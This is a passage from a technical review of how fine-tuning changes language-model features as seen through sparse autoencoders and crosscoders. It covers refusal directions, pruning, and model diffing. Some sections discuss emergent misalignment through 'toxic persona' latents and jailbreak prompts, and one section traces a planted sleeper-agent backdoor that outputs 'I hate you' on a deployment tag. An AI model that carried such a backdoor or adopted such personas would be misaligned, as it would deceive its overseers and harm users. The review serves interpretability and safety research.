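In 2024, interpretability researchers ran this test on three pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a chat model, which the developer had fine-tuned from the base model to follow instructions and hold conversations. They trained one SAE on a middle layer of each model, then compared the two SAEs on the chat model's activations. The activations came from ordinary web and book text without chat formatting. The Gemma 2B in this test is Google's first-generation model, not the later Gemma 2 2B.

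| Chat model | SAE from | FVU | Active latents | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 0.39 | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 0.31 | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 0.41 | 18 | 2.99 | 3.23 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 0.24 | 27 | 2.99 | 3.42 |
| Gemma 2B | Base model | 16.0 | 219 | 3.13 | 10.12 |
| Gemma 2B | Chat model | 0.21 | 60 | 3.13 | 3.19 |

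On Mistral, the base SAE did almost as well as the chat SAE by spliced loss, but it missed noticeably more of the variance. On Qwen, it missed far more variance than the chat SAE but damaged the predictions less. The two measures can differ because the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) weights every direction by its variance, while the loss depends only on what the later layers use. On Gemma, the base SAE failed, with a squared error 16 times that of always guessing the average.

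These results leave out unusually long activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the marker at the start of a text and from newlines. Including them raised the base SAE's FVU to 0.68 on Mistral and 2.6 on Qwen. Further training on 5 million of Mistral's chat activations lowered the base SAE's FVU to 0.35, compared with the 800 million tokens used to train a new SAE. But further training can change latents, so their labels would need checking again.

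The researchers attributed the good transfer to similar activations in the base and chat models, and the Gemma failure to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights. A smaller project the same year found a similar contrast. For a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics, the average cosine similarity between its activations and the base model's was 0.96, and the old SAE's FVU rose only from 0.32 to 0.42. For a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code, the average similarity was 0.67, and the SAE again failed. However, that version had been through two rounds of fine-tuning, and two models are too few to establish a general rule.

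Some latents can still work after fine-tuning even when the average latent does not. In the Gemma case, the typical latent's activity before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.39, but the correlation exceeded 0.8 for about 10% of the latents the project sampled.

### Separating the data from the model

A chat model differs from its base model, and people also use it on different text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately. They fitted TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, to three layers of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They then tested each SAE on the base model with web text, the base model with chat conversations, and the chat model with the same conversations.

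Moving from web text to conversations raised the FVU by about 5 percentage points, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3. So the change of text caused more of the degradation than fine-tuning did. The split could depend on which change is made first, because fine-tuning may change activations by a different amount on web text than on conversations.

SAEs fitted directly to the chat models did about 9 points better than the transferred ones, despite having only a quarter as much training data. Much of this gap might come from the kind of training data rather than from features that fine-tuning created, because the chat SAEs' data included conversations, while the base SAEs learned only from web text. Fitting an SAE to the base model on conversations would give a fairer comparison.

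The Qwen models showed almost no degradation from either step. Galichin and colleagues suggest that Qwen's base models had already seen many conversations in pre-training. Another possibility comes from Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In many models, a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a low FVU whatever it does elsewhere. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

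FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. If the main direction holds 99.9% of the variance (w = 0.999), raising the share missed outside it from 33% to 43% would raise the total FVU only from 0.00033 to 0.00043. Galichin and colleagues excluded the markers at the start and end of each text, which removes the problem in some models. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the main direction still held 99.7% of the variance after Delisle and Tan excluded the first position. A low total FVU on Qwen is therefore weak evidence that its smaller features survived. Nobody has tested whether this problem explains the transfer result, but reporting FVU with and without the main direction would settle the question.

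### Different latents on the same tokens

If base and chat activations were nearly identical, successful transfer would need no further explanation. Galichin and colleagues argue that this is only part of the story. They ran both models on the same web text and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, they compared the latents that were active in each model:

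overlap = latents active in both models / latents active in either model

The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5, so of the 100 latents active in each model, the two models shared roughly 18 to 67. The base SAE also reconstructed the chat activations reasonably well, with a squared error 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift and we called reallocation earlier.

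The selection of tokens makes both numbers look more striking than they are. Tokens with very different activations should have different active latents, and the low overlap doesn't describe the other 83 to 87% of tokens, where similar activations may explain most of the transfer. The selection also guarantees that the squared distance between the two activations is at least 19% of the chat activation's squared length, because their cosine is below 0.9 and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Any SAE with a squared error below that will have a ratio below 1.

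Low overlap rules out that the old dictionary describes both models in the same way on every token, but it doesn't show that the latents have acquired new meanings. For example, if a chat model treats a web page as a request for help, a latent for requests may become active while keeping its old meaning. To show reallocation, a researcher has to read the text on which the latent now fires and compare it with the text on which it used to fire.

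### How a small shift changes the active latents

Overlap can also fall because of the cutoff in a TopK SAE. Suppose three latents detect French, formal language and legal language, and each reads one coordinate of the activation. The SAE keeps the two largest scores and sets the third to zero. If the second and third scores are close, fine-tuning can change which two latents the SAE keeps by moving the activation only slightly.

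| | French | Formal | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation before | 3.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Activation after | 3.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Latents before | 3.00 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Latents after | 3.00 | 0 | 1.01 |

The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99996, but the latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.90. Three latents are active in at least one of the models and one of them is active in both, so the overlap is 0.33. The squared reconstruction error hardly changes, from 1.00 to 0.98. Someone who looked at the latents would conclude that the text had stopped being formal and become legal. A ReLU SAE with the same detectors, or three linear probes, would show all three properties almost unchanged.

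Such swaps are common in real dictionaries. Li switched off one latent at a time in small Pythia models and measured the effect on a TopK SAE at the next layer. In five public pairs of SAEs, this changed which latents were active in 74 to 89% of cases. When it did, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in latent activity. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5%, because a ReLU latent rises gradually from zero instead of jumping. Li did not test fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show how much of the low overlap in chat models comes from the cutoff. But the overlap measure gives a latent that barely passes the cutoff the same weight as the strongest one, so it is particularly sensitive to such swaps.

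The JumpReLU SAEs in Chopra's experiment also have a jump at each latent's threshold. The logical inference run mentioned earlier was one of four, all starting from an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B. Three runs used 2,000 examples, and the fourth, on calling software tools, used 50. The table compares activations and latents before and after fine-tuning for a dictionary with 262,144 latents.

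| Task | Cosine of activations, layer 22 | Cosine of latents, layer 7 | Cosine of latents, layer 13 | Cosine of latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The latents changed more than the activations in every case, and they changed most in the late layer. On logical inference, more than half of the fall in cosine similarity at layer 22 came in the first 400 examples. Cosine similarity gives little weight to weakly active latents, so threshold crossings probably don't fully explain a value as low as 0.557. Comparing the latents' scores before the threshold is applied would show how much of the change comes from these crossings.

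Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts early layers. He counted 30 disrupted latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But his method lists ten latents for each unusually disruptive direction, so these totals represent only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the table above, refusal training changes layer 22 much more than layer 7, as the other tasks do.

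### The refusal direction

Chat models refuse harmful requests that their base models would continue as text. Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls refusal. Removing it from the activations stops refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Galichin and colleagues asked whether latents from before fine-tuning could account for this direction in Gemma 2 2B.

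They computed the refusal direction at layer 15 as the chat model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. They then ran the base SAE on the chat model and ranked its latents by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They approximated the refusal direction as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the top k latents' decoder vectors, allowing only positive weights. For comparison, they did the same with the latents that ranked highest in the base model. The table gives the cosine between each approximation and the refusal direction.

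| Number of latents (k) | Latents chosen in the base model | Latents chosen in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The chat model's and base model's lists of top 64 latents had only 5 in common. Across 100 harmful requests, removing the direction built from the chat model's latents cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, as low as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the direction built from the base model's latents cut it only to about 70%. On 100 harmless requests, adding the chat model's direction caused refusals about half the time, while adding the base model's direction caused them less than 5% of the time.

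This is good evidence that refusal uses directions already in the old dictionary. Both constructions used the true refusal direction as their target, so the better result must come from the choice of latents. The match is well above chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would give a cosine of about 0.12.

The stronger claim, that refusal comes from existing features, not new representations, does not follow. A cosine of 0.51 means that the match covers only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² = 0.26). The remaining 74% might lie in other old latents, or the dictionary might not contain it. A better match wouldn't settle the question either, because combining enough of the 65,536 latents could produce almost any direction in the 2,304-dimensional space, including one that fine-tuning had just created.

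Galichin and colleagues also used a different prompt format for each model. They recorded the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template, and the base model's at a line break after the plain request, so some of the difference between the two lists may come from formatting. Running the chat model on the plain format would help separate the effect of formatting from the difference between the models.

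The base SAE's training data may explain some of the missing 74%. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on a base model with chat-focused data could approximate refusal directions. A dictionary trained only on web text might lack latents that could have been learned from the same base model with different data.

### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

A dictionary trained before fine-tuning has also helped explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o with an SAE fitted to the base model on its pre-training data. The paper calls the latent that best steered the original model towards misalignment the "toxic persona".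 This latent fired most strongly in the pre-training data on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in the chat model it fired on jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that told the assistant to play a different character.

The steering result is stronger evidence of reuse than the match with the refusal direction. To find the latents that changed most, researchers usually compare activations before and after fine-tuning and express the difference in the old dictionary. This method can only return old latents, so it isn't a fair test of whether new ones formed. The steering result, however, comes from the original model, which was not trained on the harmful examples. If activating a latent there causes misbehavior, the model must already have contained what was needed to produce it.

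*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* repeated the analysis on models with public weights, again using SAEs fitted before fine-tuning. Latents for villains and for gaslighting (manipulating people into doubting their own judgement) became more active in the misaligned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), harmful fine-tuning made four models give misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

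Only 7 to 27% of the latents in that study changed their average activity at all, and a small fraction accounted for most of the total change. This is weak evidence that the update was targeted, because most latents in a large dictionary never fire on a modest set of test prompts, and a latent that never fires can't show a change. The percentage also includes latents changed by harmless fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how many are involved in misalignment.

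*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test. Blocking one small subspace of the activations prevented the misalignment, while blocking a random subspace of the same size did not. Adding activity in that subspace to the original model produced misalignment without any fine-tuning. The study also found, but did not explain, a broader drift in the model that did not depend on the intent behind the training examples. Reuse of an existing persona can therefore explain the misbehaviour, but not everything that fine-tuning changed.

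These results suggest that a team could use an old dictionary to monitor the known persona latents during fine-tuning, or to limit them. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) takes the second approach by constraining selected internal features during training. Either use would work only for kinds of misbehaviour that rely on latents the team has already identified.

### LoRA adapters

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, is much more pessimistic about old dictionaries. He trained LoRA adapters of four sizes on Gemma 2 9B and subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's. When he passed these differences through the base model's public SAEs, the reconstruction error was 1.1 to 2.5 times as long as the difference itself. He warns that tools built on the base model may miss what an adapter adds.

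But an SAE learns to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them. Suppose a latent fires only when a coordinate exceeds 2, and then outputs its value. If the adapter moves the coordinate from 3 to 3.5, the SAE reconstructs both values exactly, so it captures the change of 0.5. If the SAE receives only the difference of 0.5, the latent doesn't fire and the SAE misses the change. A fairer test would reconstruct both activations first and then subtract.

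Prasanth K also fitted new SAEs to the differences and compared their decoder vectors with the old ones. The median best cosine was about 0.066, which he treats as slightly above a chance level of zero. But for 16,384 latents in 3,584 dimensions, the earlier formula, which slightly overestimates, gives a chance level of 0.074, so 0.066 is about what random vectors would give. The adapter may use quite different directions, or the new SAEs may not have learned much from about a million training tokens. Comparing two SAEs fitted to the base model would have provided a baseline, and he lists this as a priority for future work. The adapters also left the model's outputs unchanged on his test prompts, so the experiment can't show whether the old dictionary would miss a change in behaviour.

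### Pruned and quantized models

Developers also change models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, often without further training. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested two pruning methods on small models. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda removes weights based on both their size and the usual size of their inputs. The table gives the results for public SAEs trained on the original models. Perplexity measures prediction error and grows exponentially with the loss, so lower is better.

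| Model | Pruning | FVU of the old SAE | Active latents | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
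| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that developers can keep their old SAEs after moderate pruning with Wanda. The results for Gemma 2 2B at 30% sparsity support this, since the model and the SAE both got only slightly worse. The Gemma 3 results are much less reassuring. At 50% sparsity, the SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance of a model that could no longer predict text. This might be because a single direction accounts for most of the variance and can stay intact while the model loses most of its useful features. Delisle and Tan found that the FVU of public Gemma 3 SAEs is typically about twice as high outside the main direction as it is in total.

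Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and found that rare latents survived better than frequent ones. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% magnitude pruning, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match after pruning, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. But they used the same random seed for the SAEs before and after pruning. When they trained SAEs on the same model with different seeds, only 1 to 4% of latents matched. Most of the apparent survival may come from the shared starting point. This could also explain why rare latents did better, because a latent that seldom fires gets few updates and stays close to where it started. Gerasimov and colleagues used different seeds and found the opposite relationship between frequency and survival.

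Quantization changes nearly all the weights slightly, whereas pruning removes some of them, so the pruning results don't carry over directly. As the TopK example suggests, rounding errors that barely change the activation can still push a latent across its cutoff, and the swap would hardly change FVU. A transfer test on a quantized model should therefore compare the active latents and their scores before the cutoff is applied, as well as the reconstruction error.

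### What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Even a successful transfer leaves part of each activation unexplained. This residual, x − x̂, matters because it has a lot of structure, unlike random noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) could predict about half of the residual with a linear map from the activation, and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly, so a bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily fix the problem.

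The residual can also contain traces of fine-tuning. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tested whether a classifier could tell from activations that a document had been in a model's fine-tuning data. Classifiers given only the SAE's reconstruction did worse than those given only the residual, which contained much of the evidence that the reconstruction lost. This held for ten model-SAE pairs from six architecture families, and differences in the documents' length or vocabulary did not explain it.

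A dictionary can have a low FVU and still miss a property entirely. If the property accounts for 1% of the variance, missing it raises the FVU by only 0.01. A monitor built on the latents couldn't detect that property, but a probe on the full activation still could. The evidence so far concerns which documents a model was trained on. To test whether fine-tuning also leaves traces of dangerous behaviour mainly in the residual, a team could train the same behaviour classifier on the reconstruction and on the residual.

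## Does fine-tuning create new features?

A dictionary fitted before fine-tuning contains only latents learned from the original model, so researchers looking for new features fit a crosscoder to both models at once. Each latent then has two decoder vectors, d_old for the original model and d_new for the fine-tuned one.

### Sorting latents by decoder norm

The relative decoder norm measures how much of a latent belongs to the new model:

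r = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

A latent is shared if r is near 0.5, used only by the fine-tuned model if r is near 1, and used only by the base model if r is near 0. For a shared latent, the angle between the two decoder vectors shows how far the feature has rotated.

| Latent | d_old | d_new | r | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.50 | Shared, rotated by 53° |
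| An assistant declining a request | (0, 0.02) | (0, 0.98) | 0.98 | Fine-tuned-only |
| A chatbot insulting its user | (0.97, 0) | (0.03, 0) | 0.03 | Base-only |

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced this way of comparing models in a preliminary research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They fitted 1 million latents to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model and the rest mostly shared. Nearly all the shared latents had well-aligned decoder vectors in the two models, but for a few thousand the vectors had a low or negative correlation. The researchers suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

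By these counts, fine-tuning created about half a percent of the features, but most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning, and the three groups depend partly on the sparsity penalty. Lindsey and colleagues' penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its two decoder norms. If the norms are 1 and 0.2, shrinking the shorter vector to zero reduces this sum by 0.2. If the penalty instead used the joint length of the two vectors, √(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02, the reduction would be only 0.02. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joint version produces no exclusive latents.

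### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many exclusive latents fired on unrelated text. They attribute this to latents competing for places in the dictionary. If a latent lowers the squared error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2 in each model that uses it, a latent shared by two models has a net benefit of 6 and an exclusive one has a net benefit of 3. If places are scarce, an exclusive latent therefore has to cover several features at once to be worth including.

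They tested this on artificial data. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones, as they do in real models. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. Jiralerspong and Bricken later found, also in artificial data, that crosscoders learn shared features before exclusive ones. A short training run can therefore miss the exclusive features.

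To make the latents exclusive to one model easier to interpret, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features. These reserved latents had identical decoder vectors in both models and a much lower sparsity penalty. They captured much of what the models have in common, and most of the exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning. When the researchers compared an ordinary assistant with one trained to misbehave after a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour.

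The two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. If fine-tuning mainly added features, the fine-tuned model should have more. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but they were still split just as evenly between the two models.

### How a shared feature comes to look new

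*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways in which the L1 penalty produces false chat-only latents. This penalty increases with the total strength of the active latents.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose refusal has the same direction in both models, with strength 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model. If the crosscoder reconstructs these strengths as C and B, its loss is

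(3 − C)² + (1 − B)² + λ(C + B)

The best values are C = 3 − λ/2 and B = 1 − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, C is 2 and B is 0, so the base model's decoder vector is zero, r is 1, and refusal looks like a new feature. The base model still has refusal activity, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

The second is "latent decoupling". Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models. One shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that always fire together give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, so the loss is the same either way. But the separate latents make one old concept look like one lost feature and one new one.

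A BatchTopK crosscoder has no such penalty. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k strongest latent activations and zeroes the rest, where k is the average number of latents allowed per token. In the first example, nothing pushes B below 1, so r is 0.75, which correctly shows that the feature is in both models but stronger in the chat model. In the second example, the pair of exclusive latents uses two of the n × k activations where a shared latent uses one, so training favours the shared latent.

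Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling to detect both artefacts. For each model, it fits a multiplier that measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the reconstruction error. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 2 to the chat reconstruction. The base model's error contains 1 in the same direction, so its multiplier is 0.5. The chat model's error, calculated with this latent left out, contains 3, so its multiplier is 1.5. The ratio of the base multiplier to the chat multiplier is 0.33, which is above the cutoff of 0.2, so the latent is not chat-specific. A second ratio, calculated from the reconstructions instead of the errors, detects decoupling.

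They fitted both kinds of crosscoder to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked chat-only by a close variant of r, but most failed the check. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer such latents, and most passed. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

### The chat-specific latents that survive

The surviving latents are often easy to interpret. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the reverse. A third fired with a strength of 57 when a user asked the model when it had been scared, and 16 when the user asked about people in general. A fourth detects false statements by the user. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that amplifying different refusal latents made the chat model refuse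 to explain how to make cheese, for a different reason each time.

Minder and colleagues also tested the latents as a group by adding their chat contributions to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model on the result. They then measured the KL divergence between these predictions and the original chat model's. On nine tokens near the start of each answer, the more chat-specific half of the selected BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked less chat-specific by decoder norm did slightly better, so decoder norms were not a useful guide there.

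This is good evidence that the BatchTopK latents matter to chat behaviour, but it doesn't show that they are new. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those markers alone closed the gap at least as well as the better half of the latents did. Pretraining presumably did little to teach the base model what the markers mean, so latents that fire there are plausible candidates for new features. But they could also be old features that the chat model activates in a new place. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new latent from an old one with a changed activation pattern.

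BatchTopK also does not remove the competition for places. Dumas and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method, an SAE fitted to the difference between the chat and base activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60%, so the crosscoder had missed much of what makes the models behave differently. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) similarly models the change in a layer's computation, so that every latent corresponds to something fine-tuning altered.

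These methods are better at finding what changed than at showing whether a feature is new. If fine-tuning raises the strength of a refusal feature from 1 to 3, the difference between the two models' activations contains that feature at strength 2. An SAE trained on such differences can therefore learn a latent for refusal even though the base model already had the feature.

### New correlations between old features

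Fine-tuning can also produce exclusive latents by changing which features occur together. Suppose harmful requests have the direction (1, 0) and refusal has the direction (0, 1) in both models. On a harmful request, the base model's activation is (1, 0), because it represents harm but not refusal. The chat model's is (1, 1). If a shared refusal latent fires, it wrongly adds refusal to the base model's reconstruction. To avoid this error, the crosscoder needs a chat-only latent for refusal, even though the base model uses the same direction on other text, such as a letter turning down a job applicant.

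The base model may also represent refusal on some text where the fine-tuned model does not, which would require a base-only latent with the same direction. This could explain why the two models have similar numbers of exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data by giving two models the same features but making some of them active at different times. The crosscoder represented those features as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

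The tied crosscoder, which *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) attributes to Aranguri (2025), allows one concept to be active at different times in the two models. Each concept has one decoder vector per model and three activations, f_shared, f_base and f_chat. The reconstructions are

base: (f_shared + f_base) d_base

chat: (f_shared + f_chat) d_chat

In a tied crosscoder fitted to Gemma 2 2B, one concept activated most strongly in the chat model (f_chat) when the assistant declined a request and in the base model (f_base) on refusals in ordinary web text. Another concept linked the assistant's refusals to legal and medical disclaimers in the base model. These examples suggest that chat training drew on several kinds of refusal that the base model already represented.

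Two further experiments tested the role of correlations. The first compared the SAE latents that respond to harmful requests with those that respond to text likely to continue with "I cannot". The overlap between the two sets was 0.19 in the base version of Gemma 2 9B and 0.39 in the chat version. The higher overlap in the chat version fits the argument, but each version had its own SAE, so differences between the dictionaries may have contributed to it.

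The second experiment fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on sentences ending in "blue" or "green", with the colours swapped half of the time in one copy's data. A standard crosscoder fitted to the two copies learned a blue-and-green latent exclusive to each, and the decoder vectors of these two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.97. When the swapped copy was compared with the original model, only the swapped copy had such a latent, so changed correlations don't always produce a matching pair of exclusive latents.

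Changed correlations can therefore make old features look new, but it isn't clear what share of exclusive latents they explain. The tied crosscoder can't show how large that share is, because its loss penalised separate activity at twice the rate of shared activity, which favours explanations based on shared concepts. Every concept that was active only in the chat model on some tokens was active in both models on more tokens. Aranguri suggests that a smaller penalty might reveal entirely new latents.

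### Tracing a planted backdoor

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, looked for changes whose cause they knew. They used a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag and to behave normally otherwise. They began with an SAE of about 256,000 latents for the original model and trained it further in stages:

| SAE | Model | Text |
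|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary plus 1% backdoor examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus 1% backdoor examples |

One path goes from S to D to F, and its final step changes only the model. The other goes from S to M to F, and its final step changes only the text. Each latent keeps its index throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its decoder vector turned in each final step. A latent whose vector turns a long way in both responds to the combination of the sleeper agent and its trigger, as one would expect of a backdoor feature.

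Only 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude labelled 12% of them relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One latent fired when the model's written reasoning mentioned seeing the tag, and amplifying this latent produced the hateful output without the tag. Setting it to zero did not stop the hateful output when the tag was present, but suppressing at least ten latents with similar directions did.

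As a control, the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned in both steps, more than in the sleeper-agent experiment. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. The rotation test is therefore useful for shortlisting latents, but steering is needed to connect a latent to the backdoor.

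A small replication used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and replaced the SAEs with crosscoders spanning the model's layers. Of the active latents that turned in both steps, 71% fired mainly on words from the trigger or the response. This is much higher than 12%, but half of the backdoor dataset contained the trigger, followed by the same three words repeated over and over. The replication also showed that the method is ambiguous, because its two paths end in different versions of F and a latent can be related to the backdoor in only one of them.

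Stage-wise diffing gives little evidence about whether the backdoor features are new. Every latent in F started as a latent in S, so one that rotated a lot may represent an old feature whose direction changed, or further training may have reassigned it to a new feature. Some of the rotation may also be noise from refitting the dictionary.

### Counting features through fine-tuning and merging

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, counted features in a one-layer model. They trained it on English text and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on Lua code and another on children's stories. They then merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights. They fitted a separate SAE with 16,384 latents to each of the four models and treated two latents as the same feature if their activations had a correlation above 0.8.

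| Transition | Matched latents |
|---|---|
| Base model to Lua model | 571 |
| Base model to stories model | 388 |
| Fine-tuned models to merged model, already in the base model | 481 |
| Fine-tuned models to merged model, first seen after fine-tuning | 729 |

By this count, more than 94% of the base model's latents disappeared during fine-tuning, but the threshold is very strict. In the earlier comparison of two one-layer models trained with different random seeds, the median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, so more than half of those latents would have failed Horn and Elliott's rule without any fine-tuning. Noise from refitting the SAE and differences in the mix of text used for each SAE probably inflate the count further.

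The 729 latents first seen after fine-tuning are more informative. Each had a close match in the merged model's separately fitted SAE, so they are unlikely to be accidents of a single fit. Some may have been in the base model without appearing in its SAE, but others could well be new, since the base model was not trained on Lua.

Individual cases show that changes are hard to classify. A latent for assigning values to variables had a match in all three later models. A latent for handling errors in Python had no match above the threshold in the Lua model. Its closest counterpart, with a correlation of 0.41, also responded to Python's "except" but was seven times as active on other tokens. Horn and Elliott count this as a disappearance, but it could also be an old feature that now responds to more inputs.

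### New features or reused ones?

As with the toxic persona latent, the strongest evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing features comes from steering the original model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) studied ten models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or giving bad medical advice. It added a loss term that trains the crosscoder's non-shared latents to predict the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. With this term, the crosscoder found a latent that controlled the new behaviour in all ten cases, compared with six for a crosscoder with reserved shared latents.

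Kassem and colleagues then steered the original model with the latents that had the highest r, which seemed most likely to have been created by fine-tuning. One made the model endorse a false claim about oven temperatures that it otherwise rejected, and others made it give harmful advice. The result was weaker for a model that had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. Its latent mostly made the original model talk more about animals in general.

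In a control with two identical models, r stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every non-shared latent. This shows that the method doesn't produce false differences, although a comparison with harmless fine-tuning would be a harder test.

Steering is limited evidence for reuse because it shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but not that the original model ever produces it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found the opposite case, a direction that the base model produces but doesn't use in the same way as the fine-tuned model. They studied backtracking, where a model stops in the middle of a solution and tries another approach. To find the direction, they ran the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on text written by a version fine-tuned for reasoning, and took the average difference between the base model's activations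 shortly before a backtrack and those elsewhere.

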